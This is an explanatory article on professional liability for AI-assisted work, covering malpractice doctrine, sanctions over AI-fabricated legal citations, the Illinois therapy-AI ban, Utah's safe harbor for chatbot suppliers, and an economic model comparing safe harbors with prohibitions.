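# Safe Harbors for Professional Use of AI: Approved Workflows as an Alternative to Prohibitions

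## How professionals are held liable for work done with AI

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects people from a particular kind of liability if they meet certain conditions. Lawmakers and professional bodies are weighing such rules for doctors, lawyers, accountants, engineers and other licensed professionals who use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work. The protection would typically go to a professional who follows an approved workflow, which is a specified way of using an AI tool that includes checks on its output. The main alternative is a prohibition, which forbids a use of AI however careful the professional is. How much either rule would change depends on the liability professionals already face, most of which comes from general law that predates AI tools.

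A lawyer asks an AI research tool for precedents to support an appeal, copies ten citations into the brief and files it. Three of the cases do not exist. In another case, a doctor orders a chest scan and AI software marks it as clear. The doctor agrees after a quick look and sends the patient home, but the patient has an early lung tumor that is visible on the images. Both professionals relied on a tool that was wrong, but their legal positions are quite different.

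### Negligence and the standard of care

The client or patient would sue for negligence, usually called malpractice when the defendant is a professional. The claimant must prove that each of four elements is more likely than not: duty, breach, causation and damage. Duty is rarely disputed, since a lawyer plainly owes care to a client and a doctor to a patient. Breach means that the defendant fell below the standard of care, which is the care the law expects of a reasonable member of the profession. Causation means that the breach caused the harm, and damage means that the harm was a real loss, such as an injury or lost money. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) observes that medical claims in English law often fail on the evidence, partly because the doctor knows so much more than the patient about what happened.

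A claim can fail for lack of causation even when the carelessness is obvious. If the lung tumor was already untreatable on the day of the scan, the missed reading took away no chance of a cure, and the patient's claim for that loss will probably fail. The lawyer's client normally has to show that a proper brief would have won the appeal, so a lawyer who files invented cases in a hopeless appeal may owe the client very little.

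AI complicates breach more than any other element of negligence. A doctor who relies on a wrong answer from software is not negligent for that reason alone, because negligence means failing to make a reasonable choice. The claimant has to show that a reasonable doctor would not have relied on the software in the way this one did, so someone has to decide what a reasonable doctor would have done.

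In ordinary negligence cases, customary practice is evidence of reasonable care, but the jury decides and may find that an entire industry is careless. Lawyers trace this principle to the American tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper*. Medicine long had a different rule. Peters (2024) recalls that it was described in the leading treatise as a privilege, because doctors could set their own legal standard "merely by adopting their own practices." Other professions enjoy some of the same deference. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law called restatements, has approved a comment on professional liability in general. Under that comment, where professionals agree on how to do something, "the jury may not second-guess that determination" (quoted in Hall 2025, *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*).

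The institute's members approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law in 2024. It moves the medical standard a step away from custom by requiring doctors to use the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers." *Regarded as Competent* (Nikolic, 2026) describes this as a shift from professional behavior to professional judgment. Under the restatement, following a common practice no longer protects a doctor if most doctors privately think it deficient. An unusual method that peers consider sound also no longer counts against a doctor merely for being unusual, which matters for doctors who adopt AI early. But restatements do not bind courts, and New York's highest court still calls customary practice the "touchstone" of malpractice analysis. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) warns physicians that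 many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

Jurors learn what the profession regards as competent from expert witnesses. Under the restatement, a claimant must prove a doctor's breach through a qualified expert, unless the doctor admits the breach, the lapse is a matter of common knowledge, or the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence. When experts disagree, a doctor may still rely on a method that only a respectable minority of the profession accepts. The doctor must produce evidence that this school of thought exists, and the claimant must then persuade the jury that the method is unacceptable. Nikolic cites the restatement's example of a surgeon who uses an old tourniquet technique that can damage nerves. There is no breach if a respectable minority of competent physicians still uses the technique, but a jury could find one if experts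 testify that the profession no longer considers it acceptable.

English courts reach a similar result by different reasoning. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis.

The liability of the doctor with the chest scan therefore depends largely on what radiologists are willing to testify about relying on this kind of software, for this kind of patient, at the date of the scan. Where hospitals have only recently bought the software, honest experts could disagree. The lawyer cannot appeal to similar uncertainty, because a juror hardly needs an expert to see that a lawyer should not cite a case that does not exist.

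### Lawsuits, licensing boards, courts and regulators

A lawsuit is one of four ways a professional can face consequences for an AI error. The other three differ in who brings the complaint, what test applies and what the penalty is, and they generally don't require proof that a client or patient lost anything.

Courts can punish lawyers directly for what they file, and clients can lose their cases as a result. In March 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a divorce appeal in which the husband's brief contained numerous nonexistent or inaccurate citations. The wife's side attributed them to generative AI. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the court struck the brief, dismissed the husband's appeal because of the citations and referred his lawyer to the state's disciplinary counsel. News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use in state Supreme Court*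 (2026) reported 57 errors in 63 citations and said that the lawyer denied using AI. The denial would not have saved the brief, because citing fictitious cases is unacceptable whether a person or an AI invented them.

Licensing boards can restrict or end a career, and a single court filing may lead to both a court sanction and a licensing case. In May 2026, a federal judge in Alabama suspended a lawyer from practicing in that court for six months after finding false quotations in a filing, and referred the lawyer to the state bar. According to FindLaw, the harshest penalties were for hiding and destroying evidence after the judge began asking questions.

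Doctors have seen much less of this. HSJ (2026) found that the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the United Kingdom, received eight complaints about the use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first screening and investigated the other two. The low numbers probably reflect how hard the errors are to notice as much as how rare they are, since a patient may never learn that software read the scan, whereas an opposing lawyer can look up a citation in a minute.

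Regulators enforce statutes on matters such as privacy, discrimination and deceptive advertising, mostly against organizations. Four American agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, have declared that their existing powers cover automated systems, according to the US Commerce Department report *Liability Rules and Standards* (NTIA, 2024). The report cites the commission's 2015 action against sellers of a phone app that supposedly detected melanoma from photographs of moles. A hospital whose AI tool leaked patient records could face a regulatory penalty even if every diagnosis was right.

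Protecting a professional from one kind of liability does not protect them from the others. For example, a statute barring malpractice claims against the Nebraska lawyer would not have saved the brief or stopped the disciplinary referral.

### Professional user, deployer and vendor

An injured person also has to choose whom to sue. The professional user is the licensed person who works with the AI tool, here a lawyer or doctor. The deployer is the organization that adopts the tool for its work, such as a law firm or hospital. The vendor is the company that develops or sells it.

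The professional who uses AI is the easiest person to hold liable for its errors. The review *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* states that radiologists are legally responsible for their readings whether or not they rely on AI. According to Patient Safety Learning, the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, fears that they will become the "liability sink" for AI errors.

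An organization that deploys AI is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, and it can also be liable for its own, such as buying an unsuitable tool or failing to train the people who use it. Official guidance in England warns that general practices "may still be liable" for negligence claims arising from AI transcription software, Pulse reports. Courts have also started to consider the firm as well as the individual lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent further errors. *Memphis Law Firm Sanctioned Over Repeated Misuse of GenAI Tools* (2026), also from Bloomberg Law, reports that the firm itself must pay an opponent over invented quotations.

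Claims against vendors can rest on negligence, a product defect or false marketing statements. The radiology review finds little precedent for holding organizations liable when they deploy or maintain large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One reason is that many of the models carry disclaimers or advise the user to consult a professional. Another is that courts tend to focus on whether the clinician's reliance on the tool was proper.

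Each party in this chain has an argument for shifting liability to another. The software company Salesforce told NTIA that its customers decide how to use its general-purpose tools and know the risks to the people affected. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, and that the American Medical Association wants legislation to protect physicians. NTIA left the division of liability to courts, agencies and legislatures.

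### The Alabama heart-screening case

The Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 judgment in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* involved all three kinds of defendant. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he visited a clinic in Albertville in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Two family doctors owned the clinic, which licensed a screening program from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's headquarters, where employees entered them into the company's software. The software compared the results with set protocols and produced a report that marked each one "normal" or "abnormal." No independent doctor reviewed the data before the report went back to the clinic.

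Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the images themselves before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner essentially told him that he was healthy. Sampson collapsed on October 5, 2015, and died that day of an arrhythmia caused by an inherited heart muscle disease.

His widow sued for wrongful death, alleging negligence by HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors, and fraud by HeartWise and the clinic. The trial court gave summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, to every defendant on everything. The Supreme Court upheld part of that and reversed part:

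| Allegation | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the clinic and its doctors | Reversed and sent back | These defendants had never asked for summary judgment on negligence |
| Fraud by the clinic | Upheld for the clinic | No evidence that its waiting-room materials changed Sampson's course |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Reversed and sent back | Substantial evidence that Sampson relied on the company's website |
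| Negligence by HeartWise | Upheld for HeartWise | Several grounds, including the license agreement |

The court therefore never decided whether the doctors were negligent. It also did not decide whether HeartWise's advertising was false or caused the death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court.

The developer, HeartWise, escaped liability for several reasons, and Bettelheim's summary gives only one of them, that its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The agreement gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care," and the court relied on that division of work in holding that interpretation, diagnosis and referral belonged to the doctors. But the court also accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software. The widow had alleged neither kind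 of error and had no evidence of one. She had not pleaded that HeartWise designed the program negligently, and her own experts did not testify that it had. Her cardiologist expressly blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a program meant for people in their fifties. The failures she did allege were in medical care, and she conceded that the state malpractice statute covering such failures did not apply to HeartWise.

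Vendors should be cautious about relying on this judgment. A claimant who could prove that the software misclassified a result would have a case the widow did not. The marketing claim also survived. The software applied fixed screening rules, so the court did not have to consider a system that learns patterns from data and makes errors that are harder to explain.

### Blame for using the tool and for not using it

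Berz writes that under English law, a doctor who relies on software endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence is, at first sight, acting within reasonable practice. This gives the doctor a reasonable defense, but it weakens if the doctor uses the software outside its intended purpose, on a type of patient for whom it has not been validated, or despite contrary evidence. For example, a patient who has been coughing up blood needs further investigation whatever the software shows.

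A lawyer who cites a case that AI made up has almost no defense, because checking that a case exists takes a few minutes and lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry into the law before they sign a filing. A federal judge restated that duty when fining a Mississippi lawyer more than $20,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). A doctor who uses AI to read scans has a harder problem, since the only way to confirm that a scan is clear may be to read the whole scan again, in which case the software has saved no time.

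Some years later, when most competent practitioners use these tools, the doctor and the lawyer in both examples could face claims for working without them. If the doctor reads the scan alone and misses the tumor, the patient's expert can testify that any competent radiologist would have run the software, and the patient's lawyers can run it on the stored images to see whether it finds the tumor. If the lawyer, working by hand, overlooks a controlling precedent that an ordinary AI search would have found, and the client loses, the client can bring a similar claim. Neither claim needs new legal doctrine, because the standard of care changes as the profession's practice changes.

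In most fields, professionals do not yet have a legal duty to use AI. The law firm DWF's *The future is now* (2025) advised that declining to use it was not yet negligent, but predicted that accepted practice in every professional field would eventually include it. A year later, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* reported that in medicine, too, using AI was not yet customary and failing to use it was not yet negligent. Even for a tool that beats the average doctor, Berz would require the claimant to show that its advantage was decisive for the particular patient and doctor. Berz also argues that a duty to use the tool should arise only after regulatory approval, endorsement by a professional or public body, and enough disclosure for doctors to judge its limits.

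An intermediate case may reach the courts sooner, in which the hospital already has the software, it flags a shadow on the lung, and the doctor wrongly overrules it. The patient's lawyers can then point to a specific warning. Experiments in the United States suggest that lay jurors are harder on physicians who reject AI advice, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). Berz would still leave the decision with a doctor who can give clinical reasons for departing from the software. Those reasons and the software's output need to be in the patient's record, because courts may draw adverse inferences against a party that failed to preserve information within its control.

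## What a safe harbor is and how it differs from a prohibition

Under ordinary negligence law, a doctor who relies on software to read a chest scan learns whether that reliance was reasonable only after a patient has been harmed and experts have testified. A safe harbor settles part of that question in advance by specifying the legal result that follows from a given set of facts.

E-Verify is a simple example. More than a million employers a year use this American system to check new workers against a federal database. The University of Texas School of Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) explains that an employer who ran the check faces no penalty if the worker later turns out to have been ineligible. The safe harbor does not make it illegal to hire someone without the check, though the employer may then need other proof of the worker's status, such as a green card.

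### The five parts

Anyone drafting a safe harbor has to decide whom it protects, whose claims it stops, what the protected person must do, how strong the protection is, and how that person can lose it.

A hypothetical statute on chest scans might give a radiologist an affirmative defense to a patient's malpractice claim if the radiologist uses software on the state medical board's list, spends at least one minute on every scan the software marks as clear, and records the result. Radiologists would lose the defense if they kept using software they knew was malfunctioning.

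This statute protects only the radiologist, so the patient can still sue the hospital for buying poor software or the vendor for building it. It also doesn't stop the licensing board from acting, because it blocks only the patient's claim. The condition requires a sanctioned tool (a product that some authority has approved for the use), a verification step and a record. Lawyers could dispute each of these, for example by asking whether the radiologist spent the minute looking at the scan or left it open while answering the phone. A radiologist who meets the whole condition still forfeits the defense by ignoring a known malfunction.

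The statute's drafters could have made the protection stronger or weaker:

| Form of protection | Effect on the patient's lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Immunity | The claim fails however careless the radiologist was, and a judge can often end the case early |
| Affirmative defense | The claim fails if the radiologist proves every condition |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court starts from the conclusion that the radiologist took reasonable care, and the patient may overturn it with evidence |
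| Reduced penalty | The patient can win, but the radiologist pays less |
| Promise not to enforce | None, because a regulator's promise to bring no case of its own does not bind the patient |

Immunity and an affirmative defense can lead to the same result, but in practice they often differ in who has to prove what, and how soon. The choice between an affirmative defense and a presumption matters more to the patient. Suppose the patient was a heavy smoker and an expert would testify that one minute was far too short to read a heavy smoker's scan. That testimony could defeat a presumption of reasonable care but not an affirmative defense, which only requires the radiologist to prove that they spent the minute on the scan. Rule 10b5-1, the American securities rule on prearranged trading plans, also provides an affirmative defense.

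### What happens outside the harbor

A professional does not break the law merely by working outside a safe harbor. The law professor Susan Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, writes that safe harbors declare particular facts lawful and "are otherwise silent." The Next Web illustrates this with a law against reckless driving that conclusively treats any speed under 25 miles per hour as not reckless. A driver going 40 has not violated that clause, and a court would decide whether the driving was reckless just as it would without the clause. Similarly, a radiologist who skips the one-minute look would be judged by the ordinary standard of care.

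Several other legal devices can include the same workflow but differ in how they treat people who don't follow it. A mandate would require the one-minute look, so skipping it would be a violation even if the patient was healthy. A license permits an activity that would be unlawful without it. The radiologist needs one to read scans at all, but holding it is no defense to negligence. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected companies test a product for a limited time, under supervision and relaxed rules. Companies must apply to take part, whereas a safe harbor is normally open to anyone who meets its conditions.

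An exemption takes an activity out of a rule altogether. It is easy to confuse with a safe harbor because an exemption can contain one. American securities law generally requires a company to register an offering of shares, but it exempts offerings within one state. Maya Pillai, in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, describes Rule 147 as the safe harbor under that exemption, a list of objective criteria. A company that meets the criteria knows it is exempt. A company that misses one can still argue that its offering was local, but if the argument fails and no other exemption applies, it has sold unregistered shares illegally.

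Morse (2016), in *Safe Harbors, Sure Shipwrecks*, calls the opposite of a safe harbor a sure shipwreck, a rule that names conduct certain to be unlawful. The reckless-driving law would contain one if it also treated any speed over 90 miles per hour as reckless. Between 25 and 90, the vague standard would still apply. A prohibition on a use of AI works like a sure shipwreck in a profession otherwise governed by a standard of reasonable care.

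### Rules, standards and the pull of the boundary

Safe harbors and prohibitions both replace part of a standard with a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard such as "do not drive recklessly" requires when they apply it afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to use, both for people deciding what to do and for the courts that later judge them. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can cheaply work out how it applies to them.

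A rule is worth writing mainly when the same situation recurs often. Radiologists read similar chest scans with the same software many times a day, so a medical board could reasonably spend a year writing a workflow for them. It makes less sense to write one for a lawyer who asks an AI tool for help with an unusual negotiation, because the next negotiation will be different.

Rules also cover too much or too little. The one-minute rule protects a radiologist who looks at the screen for a minute without paying attention, and it leaves out an expert who needs only forty seconds. The board could write a longer rule, requiring more time for smokers and less for young patients. Kaplow treats the choice of how much detail to include as separate from the choice between rules and standards.

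An overly broad prohibition blocks careful and useful work, while an overly broad safe harbor protects careless work, to the detriment of injured patients and clients. If a safe harbor is too narrow, the professionals it leaves out are in principle no worse off than before, since the standard of care still governs them.

Morse's work gives reasons to doubt that the last point holds in practice. People change their behavior to fit a safe harbor even when they don't have to. If the government tells lobbyists that it will not question meals of up to $10 for a public official, Morse expects them to spend $10, "no more and no less." A lobbyist who would have bought a $4 coffee can safely spend more, and one who would have bought a $25 lunch cuts back to avoid doubt, even though the lunch might have been lawful.

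A sure shipwreck affects behavior differently. Suppose the government instead declared any meal over $100 unlawful and left cheaper ones to a general ban on improper gifts. Lobbyists who would have spent $150 would stay under $100. The buyer of the $4 coffee would have little reason to spend more, because a $90 lunch could still be improper. Dalhousie University's *Convergence versus Bunching* (2015), a short note on Morse's article, takes its title from this contrast.

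The one-minute rule would likewise pull radiologists toward spending one minute on each scan. Those who now glance at a clear scan for ten seconds would slow down, and those who now take four minutes would have less reason to. Whether patients gain on balance depends on how many radiologists now spend less than a minute, how many spend more, and how many more tumors they find by taking longer.

Texas schools provide some evidence that the pull is strong. In 2004 the state education agency told school districts that their special education enrollment would not raise an audit flag if it stayed at or below 8.5% of students. Over the next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, according to the University of Texas School of Law. Two figures cannot rule out other causes, but such a large drop, ending so close to the threshold, is unlikely to be a coincidence. The agency withdrew the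 policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand.

The Texas districts were intermediaries that applied the safe harbor to other people, and the harm fell on students. Morse finds this kind of harm especially likely when an intermediary wants to save on monitoring, dislikes risk, or must choose between stronger and weaker stakeholders. For example, some employers may reject any applicant who fails E-Verify, even one whose name the database misspells, because checking other documents takes time and training.

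A hospital could easily do the same with a safe harbor for AI. If its insurer or lawyers told every radiologist to follow the approved workflow, the workflow would become compulsory there, and a radiologist with a better way of checking scans would need permission to use it. Morse argues that people harmed in this way can often sue the intermediary, and sometimes the government, though success depends heavily on the facts. Legislators could reduce the problem from the start by stating in the law that departing from the workflow is not evidence of negligence.

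### Illinois: permitted uses inside a ban

Therapy is a useful test of these definitions because in 2025 two American states passed laws on AI and mental health that work in opposite ways. The Illinois bill passed the House 105–0 and the Senate 56–0, and took effect when the governor approved it on August 1 (Illinois General Assembly, *Therapy Resources Oversight*, 2025).

The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, first forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It then restricts the professionals themselves. They may not allow AI to:

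- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

Most of these limits apply however careful the therapist is. Therapeutic communication includes emotional support and reassurance for a client in distress, so a therapist may not let a chatbot comfort an anxious client between appointments, even if the therapist reads every message afterwards. The limit on treatment plans instead depends on whether the professional reviews and approves them. Because this verification step is compulsory, this part of the law is a mandate.

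The law also lists what professionals may do with AI. They may use it for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. They may also use it for supplementary support, such as keeping therapy notes, organizing referrals, and analyzing anonymized data on clients' progress, subject to a professional's review. Two conditions apply:

- The professional must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use" associated with the system.
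- If AI provides supplementary support where a session is recorded or transcribed, the client must first receive written notice that the therapist will use AI and for what purpose, and must consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw it.

The permitted uses mark the limits of the ban but do not create a safe harbor, even though they resemble an approved workflow. A therapist who goes beyond them commits a violation and faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000, but staying within them gives no protection against anyone else's claim. If the AI leaves a suicide threat out of the session notes and the client comes to harm, consent to the software is no defense under the law, and the therapist remains fully responsible for its output.

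The law also has true exemptions for religious counseling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. It excludes physicians from the definition of a licensed professional, so the four restrictions, on their face, do not apply to psychiatrists. But the rule that only a licensed professional may conduct therapy, read literally, would also bar psychiatrists from conducting it, which the legislators can hardly have intended.

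The statute's stated purpose is to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a further aim, "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers." That aim gives a legislature a reason, unrelated to errors, to prefer a ban. Better testing or more careful review might satisfy concerns about patient safety, but it would not protect therapists' jobs.

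Some courts and employers have prohibited the use of AI. In 2023 Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, issued a standing order that forbade lawyers to use AI in preparing filings for his court, with an exception for legal and internet search engines. The same year, Samsung barred employees from using generative AI tools on company devices after engineers had put confidential source code into ChatGPT. Both bans applied even if the AI's output was correct. The judge's exception has become harder to apply because search engines now use generative AI to write answers.

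### Utah: a defense for chatbot suppliers

Utah permits therapy chatbots and regulates the companies that supply them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), known as HB 452, took effect on May 7, 2025. The law covers generative AI that holds conversations like those between a client and a therapist, if the supplier claims or a reasonable person would believe that the AI can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. It does not cover scripted products such as guided meditations.

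The first half of the law consists of mandates. With narrow exceptions, suppliers may not sell or share users' health information or messages. They may not use those messages to target advertising, except to advertise the chatbot itself, and they must label any advertisement in a conversation. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, at the start of a conversation if the user has been away for seven days, and whenever a user asks. Suppliers can be fined up to $2,500 per violation.

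The second half is a safe harbor. It gives the supplier an affirmative defense to state charges of unlawful or unprofessional conduct, which include practicing a profession without a license. That is the obvious charge against a company whose chatbot behaves like a therapist. To use the defense, the supplier must show that it:

- created, maintained and implemented a written policy with the required contents
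- keeps documentation of the underlying AI models, the training data, its compliance with federal health privacy rules, its handling of user data, and its continuing work on accuracy, reliability, fairness and safety
- filed the policy with the state
- complied with all of the policy's requirements at the time of the alleged violation

The policy must state the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limitations. It must also describe the supplier's procedures on fifteen matters, which fall into five groups:

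- **Development:** involving licensed therapists, following clinical best practice, and testing the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards
- **Harm:** identifying foreseeable harms, letting users report them, responding to risks, preventing or mitigating bad outcomes, and reacting in real time to acute physical danger
- **Review:** checking regularly and objectively that the chatbot is safe, accurate and effective, with the company's own audits or outside ones as an option
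- **Information:** instructions for safe use, and making sure users understand that they are talking to AI and what it can and cannot do
- **Conduct:** putting users' safety ahead of engagement and profit, preventing discrimination, and obeying privacy and consumer protection rules

The most ambitious requirement is testing, which is meant to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. The law does not specify how to measure either risk, how many conversations to test, or who should judge them. The supplier writes its own procedures. Utah must provide a way to file the policy, but the law does not require an official to review or approve it, so a court or agency may not examine it closely until something has gone wrong.

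This arrangement gives suppliers an incentive to promise little under each of the fifteen required headings. The defense requires compliance with everything in the filed policy, so a company that commits to monthly outside audits and misses one could lose protection, even if the audit had nothing to do with the charge. A company that promises only an annual internal review runs less of that risk.

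The protection is also narrow. It applies only to charges of unlawful and unprofessional conduct, so it does not protect the supplier from a user's negligence claim or a fine for selling data. The state may still bring those charges, and the supplier then has to prove its defense. The bill's summary mentions "rebuttable presumptions," but the operative text provides an affirmative defense. Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118*, a copy of the codified section, has the same wording as the operative text.

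Even so, this part of the Utah law meets the definition of a safe harbor. Filing is voluntary, and a supplier does not break the law by choosing not to file. If accused, it has to argue, without the defense, that its chatbot was not practicing therapy unlawfully.

Utah's safe harbor for chatbot suppliers does not protect therapists. A Utah therapist who recommends a chatbot to a client is held to the same standard of care as before, even if the supplier has filed a policy and followed it. The RISE Act, a federal bill, is likewise meant to protect AI developers.

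Other states have mostly followed Illinois. In *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a survey on an app maker's website, Adam Moen (2026) reports that Rhode Island copied the Illinois law's structure almost word for word in June 2026, and that Vermont passed its own version the same month. Nevada already had its own ban, with penalties of up to $15,000. Tennessee has a much narrower law that forbids only advertising or representing AI as a qualified mental health professional. As of October 2026, Moen still listed Utah's defense for suppliers that file a policy.

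Utah legislators also considered a March draft of *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026) that would have regulated companion chatbots, with extra safety requirements for operators that serve minors. That September, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) listed twelve states with companion chatbot laws, and Utah was not among them.

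## The economic case for safe harbors and the loss they leave with victims

The main argument for choosing a safe harbor over a ban like Illinois's is economic, and it has four premises:

1. Nobody can yet say with confidence what courts will accept as reasonable use of AI.
2. People who face an uncertain legal standard tend to take too much care or too little.
3. A clearly described practice that the law protects leads them to take the right amount.
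4. A ban also removes the uncertainty, but it gives up whatever the tool is worth.

In medicine, liability is uncertain because doctors can face claims both for following AI advice and for rejecting it, and English courts have had little chance to decide when either is negligent. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. In law, the uncertainty depends on the task. Lawyers know that judges will object to an invented citation, but it is much less clear how closely they must check an AI summary of ten thousand emails.

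### How uncertainty changes the care people take

Richard Craswell and John Calfee developed the standard model of this problem in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), and a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In the working paper, a person chooses how much risk, x, to impose on others. More risk brings the person a benefit B(x), such as time saved, and causes other people an expected harm L(x). The person does not know how much risk a court will tolerate, only the chance F(x) that it will find x excessive and order payment for the whole harm. The person's expected gain is therefore:

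P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

The best level of risk for society, x*, is the one that makes B(x) − L(x) as large as possible. At that level, a little more risk changes the person's own expected gain at this rate:

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

L′ and F′ are the rates at which the expected harm and the chance of liability rise with risk. The first term is positive and encourages carelessness, because people may never have to pay for the extra harm. The second term encourages excessive care, because each reduction in risk lowers the chance of having to pay for all of the harm. The person chooses x* only if the two terms cancel, which may not happen even when courts are right on average. Calfee and Craswell give a plausible case in which courts err equally in both directions and people still take too much care.

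The same idea is easier to apply when stated in terms of care:

private cost = cost of care + chance of being found negligent × expected harm

Suppose, using invented figures, that an error by an AI tool would do $1,000,000 of harm, and the professional using it can check its output once, twice or not at all. After an error, strict courts find the user negligent 100% of the time if the user made no checks, 90% after one check and 0% after two. Where courts are lenient or few victims sue, the chances are 12%, 10% and 0%.

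| Care taken | Cost of care | Risk of the error | Expected harm | Total cost to society | User's cost, strict courts | User's cost, lenient courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | 1% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,200 |
| One check | $1,000 | 0.3% | $3,000 | $4,000 | $3,700 | $1,300 |
| Two checks | $3,500 | 0.2% | $2,000 | $5,500 | $3,500 | $3,500 |

One check is best for society, but the user does not choose it under either kind of court. Under strict courts the user checks twice, because the second check costs $2,500 and removes $2,700 of expected liability, even though it prevents only $1,000 of expected harm. Under lenient courts the user does not check at all, because a $1,000 check would reduce expected liability by only $900.

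Suppose a safe harbor protects anyone who makes one check. Making one check then costs the user $1,000 under either kind of court, less than any other option, so lawmakers do not need to know which way the courts lean. Calfee and Craswell considered other corrections, such as changing the size of damages or the legal standard, but these depend on estimates of how courts err.

To compare a ban in the same way, suppose the tool is worth $7,000 per use in time saved and human errors avoided. Unchecked use costs society $10,000, so a ban is better than leaving the law alone if courts are lenient. But one check lowers the cost to $4,000, so a safe harbor for that check is better still and leaves society $3,000 ahead on each use. A ban would be the best choice if the tool were worth less than $4,000, because even well-checked use would then cost more than it was worth.

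This analysis assumes that lawmakers protect the right check. Suppose they protect a useless one, such as ticking a box to confirm review, which costs $200 and leaves the risk at 1%. The user will choose it under either kind of court, and the total cost to society will be $10,200, higher than in any row of the table.

The harm from that mistake depends heavily on what users were doing before the safe harbor. Under strict courts, protecting the right check saves society $1,500 per use, while protecting the useless one costs an extra $4,700. Lawmakers would have to pick the right check more than three times in four for the safe harbor to save money on average. Under lenient courts, the right check saves $6,000 and the useless one adds only $200 to losses that were already high, so the safe harbor saves money on average even if lawmakers are usually wrong. Safe harbors are therefore most attractive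 in professions where people currently check too little.

The model assumes that professionals are indifferent to risk and can estimate their chances in court. It also leaves out insurance, which would pay most of a $1,000,000 judgment. An insured doctor worries more about premiums, lost time and reputation. More uncertainty also doesn't always hurt the people it affects. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), the effect on firms depends on the source of the uncertainty and how the law is enforced. Uncertainty hurts firms when bigger departures from the law are more likely to bring enforcement.

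### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Verdicts on medical AI are too rare to show how courts decide such cases, so researchers have given invented malpractice cases to members of the public. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 survey of a nationally representative sample of American adults. The analysis covered 1,356 responses after exclusions, mostly for failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a physician treating ovarian cancer with help from a hospital's AI system. The system recommended either a standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

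Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults, and got these average ratings:

| Dose given | AI's advice | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Nonstandard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

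Survey participants judged the physician more reasonable when the AI had recommended the dose, whichever dose it was. Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a replication. The pattern did hold, but the effect fell to about a third of its earlier size, from 1.22 points in 2020 to 0.42 points in 2023. The two studies recruited people through different survey companies, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion.

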